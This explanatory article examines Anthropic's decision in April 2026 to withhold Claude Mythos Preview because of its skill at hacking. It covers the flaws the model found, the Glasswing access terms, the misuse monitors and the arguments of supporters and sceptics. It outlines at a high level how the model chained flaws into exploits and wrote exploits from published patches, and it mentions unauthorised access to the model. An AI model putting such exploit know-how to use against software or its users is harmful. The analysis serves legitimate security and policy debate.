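# Anthropic's defense of withholding Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

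## What Anthropic announced in April 2026 and how the dispute began

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and can write, reason and operate a computer. The American AI company Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered the model only to selected companies and maintainers of critical software, for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Rivals, AI researchers and security experts soon said the warning was exaggerated, that it served Anthropic's own interests, or that it was a pretext for keeping powerful AI in few hands.

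Anthropic has since released other models under the Mythos name, beginning with Mythos 5 in June 2026. The April dispute concerns only Mythos Preview.

### A general-purpose model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical document on Mythos Preview's abilities and safety, describes a general model that far outdoes its predecessors at software engineering, reasoning, office work and help with research. Anthropic did not build it for hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, call its skill at attacking software "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The close reading of code that lets a model repair a mistake also lets it exploit one. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* made the same point on the day of the launch. Any developer whose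 models get better at programming may therefore arrive at the same ability without aiming for it.

The model showed signs of being unusually capable during training. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, the first of its kind at the company, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff began using it on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

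### What Anthropic published on 7 April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the decision and named the company's partners. The claim that drew the most attention was that Anthropic had used Mythos Preview over a few weeks to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, in every major operating system and every major web browser. The technical post by Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, described for specialists the testing and the few findings the team felt free to discuss.

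The system card was the longest of the three publications, at about 245 pages, and Anthropic's first for a model it was not putting on general sale. In a footnote, Anthropic says its decision to withhold the model does not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous model capabilities. Because none of Anthropic's own rules required it to withhold Mythos Preview, outsiders had no published threshold against which to check the decision.

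### The OpenBSD flaw, and the vocabulary of the dispute

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and organisations run it on firewalls and other machines that guard their networks. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to find a bug in it that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The bug was in the code that tracks which pieces of a message have arrived when two computers exchange data. Two small oversights combined to let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it remotely and repeatedly.

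A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one. A vulnerability does not always lead to an exploit. In FFmpeg, which many services rely on to process video, the team found a 16-year-old vulnerability that they thought would be hard to turn into a working attack. Defenders can do a lot with a list of vulnerabilities, but an attacker needs an exploit, and Anthropic was alarmed mostly because the model could also write exploits.

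The OpenBSD flaw was also a zero-day, a vulnerability previously unknown to the software's developers, who have therefore had zero days to fix it. Once they release a fix, or patch, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it remains a danger on every machine without the patch. Carlini and colleagues also used zero-days as a test, because a model may repeat a known flaw from its training text but cannot have memorised one that nobody had written about.

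Severity is how much harm a vulnerability could do, and it is usually rated low, medium, high or critical. The OpenBSD flaw let an attacker stop a machine. A 17-year-old flaw the model found in FreeBSD, a related operating system, was more severe because it gave an attacker complete control of certain servers.

A false positive is a reported vulnerability that turns out not to be one. Flaws like the one in OpenBSD are simple to check because automatic tools can detect whether the program crashes. Carlini and colleagues concede that there is no such near-perfect check for logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person.

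The search required little human effort. The team placed a program and its source code in a computing environment cut off from the internet, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it work. They assigned separate copies of the model to different files, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain mistakes. Another copy then read the reports and filtered out the trivial ones. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but the team adds that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

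Anthropic then followed coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the maintainer, the person or group that looks after the software, and publishes details only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw, the maintainers patched it, and the company then described it in public. But according to Carlini and colleagues, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found, in part because Anthropic had professional contractors check reports by hand before sending them out.

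For some of the secret findings, the team published a cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint of a hidden document that later lets anyone check that the document existed and was not changed. They promised to release each document within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the flaw, which meant by 20 August for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement. A commitment proves only that Anthropic held some file on 7 April, and the team themselves point out that the file could be empty. Throughout April, people were therefore arguing over thousands of flaws when outsiders could examine only a handful.

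### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen users instead of releasing it to everyone. It named twelve launch partners, including itself. The other eleven were the cloud computing providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the device maker Apple; the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. These organisations could use the model to scan their own products and open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. People who maintain open-source projects could apply for access through a separate scheme.

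Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for free use of the model. It also donated $4 million, of which $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. After the initial period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $125 per million output tokens, which it writes. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. A job in which the model read ten million tokens of code and wrote one million would cost $375.

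The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work. Within that limit, they had more freedom than ordinary customers would get, because the safeguards on Mythos Preview detected potentially harmful use but did not block it. Automatic monitors looked for uses ranging from those with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing computer worms, to routine work that could still do harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic chose not to block these uses because it had vetted the users and wanted them to be able to work. Anthropic said it planned to block the worst uses in widely released models with strong hacking skills.

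Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had better safeguards. It promised to report publicly within 90 days, or by early July, on what the partners had learned and fixed.

### From the leak to Altman's podcast

The story had started to come out before Anthropic was ready to tell it.

- 26 March: Fortune magazine reported that Anthropic had left draft blog posts about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, where anyone could read them. Anthropic then acknowledged to Fortune that it was testing the model. According to the news site Axios, the company also warned government officials that month about what the model could do.
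- 7 April: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) carried the news the next day. Also on 7 April, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of large American banks to warn them about the model. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, wrote the same day that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".
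- 9 April: Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the "Mythos drama" as self-delusion in a post on X that NewsX reproduced. LeCun was replying to AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws.
- 10 April: the Bank of Canada met that country's major banks and financial firms about the model.
- By 14 April: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had published its own trial of the model. In AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* it reported a step up over earlier models, on simulated networks that nobody was defending. Willison (2026) linked to the results that day as support for Anthropic's claims.
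- 16 April: Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) showed the circle of users already widening.
- About 21 April: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, talked about Mythos on a podcast episode, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. On 21 April Bloomberg also reported that a few members of a private online chat group had got into Mythos Preview without permission on the very day of its announcement.

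Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and regular critic of the AI industry, wrote an early sceptical post, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, which is undated. He wrote it while few facts were available and bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", referring readers to a thread by the AI and security expert Heidy Khlaaf for the reasons.

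The bank meeting did more than any post to bring the warning to public attention. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the officials called it at short notice and summoned chief executives including those of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Many were already in Washington for another meeting. Anthropic was then fighting the Trump administration in court because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the court case.

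The meeting shows that senior officials took the warning seriously, but it is not independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. It took place on the day of the announcement, and Anthropic writes that it had already been discussing the model's abilities with US officials. According to Anthropic's system card, outside groups, including some government bodies, had tested the model before then, but Bloomberg's report does not indicate that Bessent and Powell relied on those tests. The officials may have known more than the public did, but they have not said what.

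The government's role in the decision is also unclear. Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). On 10 April, in remarks quoted by Bloomberg, he spoke of Anthropic "agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the decision three days earlier as its own. Both accounts could be true if the company made the choice and then gave the government an assurance, but Hassett's wording suggests a larger government role than anything in the announcement.

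### Where the two sides parted

People disagreed about how large an advance Mythos Preview was, though hardly anyone thought it was useless. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity and privacy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Scientific American in *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that defenders should take it seriously, and that many colleagues thought it "pretty much what was expected". People also disagreed about whether cheap public models could already do the same, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If they could, withholding Mythos Preview protected very little. Other disagreements were about whether the thousands of reported flaws were real and as severe as Anthropic rated them, and whether limited access gave defenders a useful head start or mainly gave large companies an advantage over everybody else.

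Sceptics also questioned Anthropic's motive. They pointed out that OpenAI had temporarily withheld its text generator GPT-2 as dangerous in 2019, yet far stronger models later went on general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, said Anthropic's caution might be justified but also had "elements of a publicity stunt". A warning can be both correct and good advertising. Marcus credited Anthropic with restraint but repeated a friend's remark that outsiders cannot tell justified panic from marketing. He concluded that governments should oversee what AI companies release instead of leaving the choice to their chief executives.

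## Anthropic's argument for limiting access

Anthropic gave its reasons for withholding Mythos Preview piecemeal, in the three documents of 7 April and in two more posts on 22 May. Put in order, they come to five premises:

1. Mythos Preview can find serious flaws in the world's most widely used software, and write working exploits for them, with very little human help.
2. People with no security training can use it to do this.
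3. Nobody yet has safeguards strong enough to stop the users of a publicly released model from misusing these skills.
4. Other developers will soon have models that are just as capable, and some may release them without such safeguards.
5. Defenders who get the model first can start fixing the most important software before that happens.

Anthropic concludes that it should give the model to defenders now and offer models of this class to everyone only once it has better safeguards.

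The model's hacking skill, its ease of use and the lack of safeguards would be reasons not to release it even if Anthropic had no competitors. Competition makes the matter urgent. If no rival were close, Anthropic could keep the model to itself. But it expects rivals to catch up, so withholding the model has a lasting benefit only if people fix software flaws in the meantime.

### What the model can do alone, and who can use it

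According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found nearly all of these flaws, and wrote many of the exploits, without human guidance. A person still had to choose the software and start the run, but an attacker could do that just as easily with any open-source program.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access. They were most worried that the model could turn a flaw into small building blocks, such as the power to read memory that should be off limits, and combine these into a complete attack.

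Carlini and colleagues describe a case in which the model exploited flaws in Linux that maintainers had already patched. One flaw let the model read, but not change, the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The model used this to learn the address of a block of memory it controlled, and put fake administrator's credentials there. It then used a second flaw to make the kernel accept them. The work took under a day and cost under $2,000.

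Breaking into a real organisation takes more than a working exploit. The outside testers cited in Anthropic's system card had seen the model carry out complete attacks only on simulated networks with weak defences.

The evidence about non-experts is a single anecdote. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way to run their own commands on someone else's machine over a network, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The team does not say how many engineers tried or how often the model failed. The engineers also worked at an AI company, so they presumably could program and knew how to set a model to work for hours. The anecdote suggests that a competent programmer no longer needs a background in security. It is weak support for Anthropic's claim on 22 May that releasing such a model without safeguards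 would soon make hacking far cheaper and easier for "almost anyone in the world".

A controlled trial comparing how beginners do on the same hacking task with and without the model would be better evidence. Anthropic ran trials of this general kind for biological risks, measuring how much the model helped people with doctorates in biology. The system card's chapter on cyber skills includes benchmark scores and outside tests, but no such trial.

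### One skill for repair and attack

A model that could repair software without being able to attack it would avoid the problem, but Anthropic regards both skills as products of the same general progress in coding.

The two oversights behind the OpenBSD bug show why the skills of fixing and exploiting bugs are hard to separate. When another computer reported which stretches of data had arrived, OpenBSD checked that the end of each stretch was plausible but did not check the start. It also compared positions by subtracting one number from another, which gives the wrong answer when the two are more than about two billion apart. By reporting a starting point that far away, an attacker could make OpenBSD treat one number as lying both before and after the same stretch of data. The programmers had assumed this was impossible, and the machine crashed when it happened. Someone who understands these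 oversights can see how to fix the bug, by checking the starting point, and also how to exploit it.

Carlini and colleagues consider exploit-writing a mostly mechanical process of chaining known techniques, and point out that most human attackers do not invent new ones either. On this view, a model that is good at code and was trained on a lot of text about past bugs needs little else to write exploits.

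Anthropic stated that it did not explicitly train the model to hack, but the training text may still have included material on hacking. When the team asked the model to exploit some known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs that other people had already published. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for what it intended the training to do.

Anthropic has since tried to separate the two skills, at least in part. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it said it had experimented during training with selectively limiting the model's cyber skills. If that worked well, Anthropic would have less reason to withhold future models. Opus 4.7 was better than its predecessor at software engineering and worse than Mythos Preview at hacking, but it was also less capable than Mythos Preview in general, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the experiment achieved.

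### The missing safeguards, and the trial on Opus

On 22 May, Anthropic said it had not released a model of this class because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause severe harm.

Such safeguards are hard to build because a harmful request can look the same as a harmless one. Discussing another of its models, Fable 5, Anthropic later explained that it wants defenders to be able to scan their own code for flaws, but that the same scan could be an attacker's first step. If the code is open-source, a maintainer and a criminal can submit the same file with the same question, so a filter that refuses the criminal also refuses the maintainer.

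Anthropic had vetted the Glasswing partners, so it could leave their requests unblocked, but it cannot vet the whole public. Anthropic wrote in the system card that for general release it planned to block the worst uses and, "in many or most cases", riskier work such as exploit development. It did not list routine searches for flaws among the uses it would block.

Anthropic first tested the new safeguards on Opus 4.7, a less capable model released nine days after the Mythos announcement, because a failure there would do less damage. The safeguards automatically detected and blocked requests that appeared to involve prohibited or high-risk hacking. Security professionals could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program if the safeguards blocked their legitimate work.

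Testing safeguards on a weaker model first is sensible, and it can show how often the filters get in the way of honest users. It shows less about determined attackers, who have less to gain from breaking a weaker model's safeguards. Five weeks after Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic still thought its safeguards were not good enough for a model like Mythos Preview. It had set no standard for them in the April announcement.

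In its May post, Anthropic clarified that general release would depend on "far stronger safeguards." It set no target for patching, though one might expect such a target if the purpose of withholding the model was to give defenders time to fix flaws.

### Attackers first, defenders later

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect models like this to favour defenders once the industry has adjusted. They base this on the history of fuzzers, which are automatic tools that feed a program millions of randomly generated inputs and watch for crashes. When people first used fuzzers on a large scale, some feared that attackers would find flaws faster. The team say this happened, but that fuzzers then became a standard tool of defence. The OSS-Fuzz project, for example, uses them to test important open-source software.

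They expect language models to follow the same course because defenders can use a model to find and fix flaws in code before they ship it. They also think defenders will direct their resources more efficiently than attackers. In the short run, they write, attackers could have the advantage "if frontier labs aren’t careful about how they release these models".

The short run is harder for defenders because the world already depends on decades of code that nobody checked with such a model. For each flaw, someone has to confirm the report, the maintainer has to write and test a patch, and users have to install it, while an attacker can skip all of these steps. By 22 May, Anthropic wrote that progress was limited by how fast people could verify, report and patch flaws, and no longer by how fast they could find them. It described the interim period, with fast discovery and slow repair, as a new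 source of risk.

A published patch can even help attackers for a while, because it reveals what was wrong with the old version and many users take weeks or months to install it. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write an exploit from little more than a flaw's public identifier and a reference to the change that fixed it. That work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. They advise users to install updates much faster, automatically where possible.

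The history of fuzzers is a good precedent for automated flaw-finding but a much poorer one for automated exploit-writing. In one respect the comparison understates the benefit to defenders, since Mythos Preview found flaws that fuzzers had missed. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line of code in the video software FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. But a fuzzer only produces a crash, and an expert must still work out whether and how to turn it into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview can also do the expert's part.

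Fuzzing is also an odd precedent for limiting access. Anyone could download AFL, the fuzzer that Carlini and colleagues name, for free. Defenders benefited more than attackers even though both had the tool, so the example could equally support releasing Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have to answer that the transition will be rougher this time because the new tool does more of the attacker's work and improves much faster.

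### How long the lead might last

In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic's Logan Graham, a co-author of the technical post, estimated that comparable models from other companies were six to 18 months away. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available in six to 12 months. In a later post about expanding Project Glasswing, Anthropic again estimated that many other companies would have such models in six to 12 months.

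Others thought the lead might be shorter. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor told Platformer that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. The day after the announcement, Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that sceptics later pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

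These estimates refer to different events. The defenders' head start ends when somebody makes an equally good model available to people who would misuse it, without safeguards that can stop them. A rival that builds such a model but restricts access does not end the head start. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to offer its model only to a small set of companies. An open-weight model would end the head start most thoroughly, because its developer cannot monitor or block what people do with a downloaded copy.

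Limiting access may itself lengthen the lead slightly. Just Security, a publication on law and security policy, observes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Companies will find Mythos Preview harder to distil if they cannot use it. Even so, Just Security concludes that restricting release "only buys time".

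### What a head start is worth

The value of that time depends on how defenders use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has found 1,000 serious flaws, defenders fix 100 a month, and rivals catch up in six months. By then defenders have fixed 600 flaws and 400 remain. The number fixed is the monthly patching rate multiplied by the months of lead, up to the total of 1,000.

The table gives the number of flaws still open when rivals catch up, for other rates and other leads.

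| Flaws fixed per month | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead | 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 850 | 700 | 400 | 100 |
| 100 | 700 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the patching rate fixes as many flaws as doubling the lead. To fix all 1,000 flaws in six months, defenders would have to fix about 167 a month. With 18 months, the top of Graham's range, they would need to fix about 56 a month. Anthropic can do little about how fast its rivals work, so it can improve the outcome most by helping maintainers patch faster.

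Counting all 600 closed flaws as a benefit of withholding the model would be wrong, because defenders would have fixed flaws after a general release too. A fairer measure is how long flaws stay open while attackers have an equally good model. Suppose Anthropic had released Mythos Preview on the first day and defenders had still fixed 100 flaws a month. The number of open flaws would have fallen steadily from 1,000 to zero over ten months. That is an average of 500 open flaws for ten months, or 5,000 "flaw-months" of exposure. With a six-month lead, the exposure starts at 400 flaws and falls to zero over four months, which comes to 800 flaw-months, or 84% less.

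A general release would also have given the model to many more defenders, who might have patched faster. With a six-month lead, the release would have to raise the patching rate from 100 flaws a month to more than 625 to do better than limited access. With a three-month lead, doubling the rate would make the two options nearly equal, at 2,500 flaw-months for general release and 2,450 for limited access. So the case for limited access is strong if rivals are at least six months behind, but much weaker if they are only three months behind.

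The sums are simple because they leave a lot out. They and Anthropic's argument both depend on several assumptions:

- Attackers cannot already find and exploit the same flaws with models they can get today. If they can, the lead is zero, whatever Anthropic does.
- The model stays with the people Anthropic chose. The members of a private chat group who reportedly got in on the first day are a reminder that it may not.
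- The partners look after the software that matters most, and fix the worst flaws first. Four hundred minor flaws left open are better than forty critical ones.
- The supply of flaws runs down. If new code and further searching add 50 flaws a month, 700 are open after six months instead of 400.
- Users install the patches. If they take a month to do so, only the fixes from the first five months protect anyone when rivals catch up, and the number of flaws closed in practice is 500.

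Another assumption is that danger falls in proportion to the number of open flaws, though an attacker needs only one to get in. If an organisation's systems contain five of the 1,000 flaws, picked at random, the chance that all five have been fixed is about 8% when defenders have fixed 600 of the 1,000, and 59% when they have fixed 900. Most of the benefit to such an organisation comes from fixing the last few hundred flaws, and a short head start may end before defenders get to them.

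The head start still has some value. Many attackers are not after a specific victim, so fewer unpatched flaws would leave them fewer targets. But a head start could mean anything from near-complete protection to very little, and in April nobody outside Anthropic and its partners had the figures to tell which. In May, Anthropic's first patching figures showed that maintainers were struggling to keep up.

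### A judgment outside the scaling policy

In the system card, Anthropic says it withheld Mythos Preview because its testing had shown that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model.

The text of the policy supports the footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force on the day of the announcement, sets four thresholds at which a model needs extra precautions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covers sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily, and one covers the automation of research. None concerns cyberattacks. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under the policy, it concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. That part of the system card gives no reason to expect that Anthropic would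 withhold the model.

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic reserves the right not to train or deploy a model in circumstances the policy does not cover. Anthropic clarified this wording on 2 April, five days before the announcement, and said the previous version had given it the same freedom. By then its staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than five weeks, but the company did not add a threshold for cyberattacks.

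Anthropic has a framework that covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers by capability. It wrote the framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, which requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But Anthropic does not mention the framework when it explains the release decision in the system card, so the decision appears to have been a separate judgment.

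Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale but did not pause development, which makes the decision easier to reconcile with the thinking behind the policy. Anthropic had rewritten the policy in February because, it argued, one company pausing while others press on may leave the world less safe, with the least careful developers setting the pace. Although withholding a model that rivals will soon match resembles that kind of one-sided restraint, Anthropic's staff and partners went on using Mythos Preview, and the company continued to develop new models. Giving up general sales of one model for a time is a much smaller sacrifice than halting research, and it does not let competitors pull ahead technically.

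The policy does promise a delay if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither condition applied in April. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not automate or greatly speed up AI research, which is what "highly capable" means here, and it expected competitors to catch up soon. Anthropic could therefore have put the model on general sale without breaking the policy, and the policy did not prevent it from changing its mind later.

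## Who supported the decision, and what they had at stake

Plenty of people outside Anthropic backed its decision to withhold Mythos Preview, though many said only that the model's hacking ability was real. Others also said Anthropic was right not to release it. Hardly anyone defended the list of companies that got access.

### Support for the claim about the model's abilities

The most informative endorsement came from Mozilla, which had tried an early version of the model on the code of its Firefox browser. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published on 21 April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Firefox's latest release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that trial. Holley had seen no type of flaw that people can find and the model cannot, but also no flaw that an elite human researcher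 could not have found.

Holley thinks this is good news for defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of expert work looking for it, while a defender has to find them all. If a machine can cheaply find every flaw that a person can, those months of work no longer give the attacker an advantage. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), as long as defenders can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

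Neither man said in these posts that Anthropic was right to withhold the model. Holley's argument could support releasing it, because if more defenders had such a tool, they could find and fix the remaining flaws sooner.

Partners' launch statements were vaguer. Cisco's Anthony Grieco said AI had "crossed a threshold" that made protecting critical infrastructure more urgent. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* quotes Microsoft's Igor Tsyganskiy as calling the opportunity to improve security with AI "unprecedented". Both statements are about AI in general, and neither mentions a test of Mythos Preview or the decision to withhold it.

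Some independent specialists also thought the ability mattered. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Spencer Whitman of the AI security firm Gray Swan, who said the hard part was finding weak points among millions of lines of code and then proving they were exploitable. Whitman was explaining why Anthropic's claim would be significant, and had not checked it.

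Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, called the model a real development that Anthropic was right to take seriously, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk*. But in more than ten years of authorised break-ins at hundreds of organisations, O'Reilly had rarely needed a zero-day. If criminals can usually get in by easier routes, a model that finds thousands of zero-days adds less danger than people might assume from the number.

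### Support for withholding the model

Simon Willison called the restriction necessary on the day of the announcement. He found OpenBSD's public notice of the fix, dated 25 March, and traced the change to code about 27 years old. This confirmed the flaw and its age, but not how Anthropic had found it or whether thousands more existed.

Willison also relied on what open-source maintainers had been saying. Greg Kroah-Hartman, of the Linux kernel, and Daniel Stenberg, of the file-transfer tool curl, had both said that AI-written bug reports used to be mostly junk and were now often good. Both were speaking before the announcement and about AI tools in general, so they were not endorsing Mythos Preview. Willison acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He still thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off, although he was not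 getting access himself.

Alex Stamos called Project Glasswing "really necessary". He had estimated that defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up. He told Platformer that ransomware gangs could then find and exploit flaws without leaving traces for the police, since no developer can monitor a downloaded model. Platformer's columnist said that having a fiancé who works at Anthropic was one reason for seeking outside opinions.

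The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the decision at greatest length. In *Claude Mythos #2*, he called every alternative "vastly worse". Boaz Barak of OpenAI had urged Anthropic to release a version that erred towards refusing too many hacking requests, arguing that a developer learns much more about a model by releasing it. Mowshowitz replied that defenders first needed enough time to secure the most important software, and he doubted that the model could reliably recognise an attacker who was trying to fool it.

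Zvi quoted estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of the damage a release might have done. Greenblatt guessed at hundreds of billions of dollars if Anthropic had released the model with open weights, and tens of billions if it had offered the model through its own servers in early March, with safeguards developed in a few weeks. He stressed that he was not a cybersecurity expert and had little confidence in either number.

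The second guess is more relevant because Anthropic does not normally release open-weight models. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs around $500 billion a year worldwide, so damage of $10 billion to $90 billion would equal 2% to 18% of a year's total. That would be serious enough to justify waiting a few months, but far less severe than the collapse some commentators imagined.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, praised Anthropic for helping to fix the flaws when a government might have kept them secret and used them. He asked whether the Chinese government would have let a Chinese company give such a capability to defenders, and whether the American government would have done so with similar control over AI. This is a good argument for reporting flaws to maintainers, but Anthropic could also have done that before a general release.

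Bloomberg's editorial board gave the broadest endorsement. In *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (24 April 2026), it called Anthropic's whole handling of the model, from the restriction to the work with partners, a "public-spirited process". But the board relied on Anthropic for its account of the thousands of flaws.

Some support came later from people who had used Claude Fable 5, a related model that went on general sale in June. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepted the case for the cautious roll-out after its author had tried the model.

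### Support for the choice of partners

Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, a launch partner, made the clearest case for the way Anthropic shared the model. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) argued that volunteers maintain much of the software the world relies on, yet only organisations with large budgets could afford the best security tools. He said free access for maintainers would correct this. He added that Kroah-Hartman, who was sceptical at first, now found some AI-written patches "pretty good", which matters because maintainers need fixes more than further reports.

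Zemlin also wrote that access should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few". Anthropic partly addressed this by letting maintainers apply for access, but it still chose who received it. Some open-source developers therefore drew the opposite conclusion from the same principle and told Nolan that the world would be safer if every defender had the model.

Other supporters had reservations about who was making the decision. Willison wanted OpenAI to take part because its models were already known for finding flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called release decisions "more than one company's responsibility" and asked Anthropic to share much more information, though not necessarily the model.

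Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was among those most alarmed by the model. In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, he was also "deeply uncomfortable" with any company or government having unrestricted use of it (Wiblin, 2026). The two views are compatible, because Anthropic still has the model even if it keeps it from criminals.

### What the partners could see

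Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. They could run it on their own code, including private code, and ask the engineers who wrote it whether each reported flaw was real. They could also see how often the model failed and how much help it needed, while outsiders had only the handful of published examples.

Julian Totzek-Hallhuber of the security firm Veracode, which was not a launch partner, told Salmon (2026) in *Anthropic launches Glasswing AI cyber coalition with partners* that the results were impressive but "hard to test or validate" without access to the model. Mozilla made validation a little easier by releasing its fixes publicly, so that other programmers could examine the changes.

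The partners learned much about the model's abilities from their experience with it, but less about whether Anthropic should withhold it, which also depended on how soon rivals would catch up and whether safeguards would hold. Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models, so they may have known better than most how close competitors were, but they did not include that information in their public statements of support.

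Zvi quoted a commentator who asked why Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, would lie on its behalf. This is a fair argument against the idea that Anthropic made the whole thing up. Apple, Google and Microsoft had another reason to object to a false claim, because Anthropic's warning covered their own operating systems and browsers.

The argument is weaker evidence that Anthropic accurately described the size of the advance. A general statement about AI and security commits a company to very little, and it would still be true if Mythos Preview were only somewhat better than its predecessors. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, though rivals of Anthropic, also stood to gain from its success because they had all invested in it or agreed to do so.

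### What supporters stood to gain or lose

| Supporters | Possible gain | Risk if the warning was false |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Early access, and business from offering the model on their cloud platforms | Needless alarm about their own products |
| CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks | Early access, and more demand for security products | The trust of customers who rely on their judgment of threats |
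| JPMorganChase | A chance to find flaws in its systems before criminals did | Wasted work by its security staff |
| Linux Foundation | Free access for maintainers, and $2.5 million for two security groups | The goodwill of volunteers already swamped with reports |
| Mozilla | Help in securing Firefox | Embarrassment if its published fixes turned out to be trivial |
| Independent writers | Readers and attention | Their reputation for good judgment |

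The free credits cannot explain the large companies' support. If the 11 outside launch partners and 40 others had shared the full $100 million equally, each would have received about $2 million, a large sum for a small open-source project but very little for Microsoft or Google. Early access was worth more to the large companies than the credits because it let them fix their products before attackers had a similar model.

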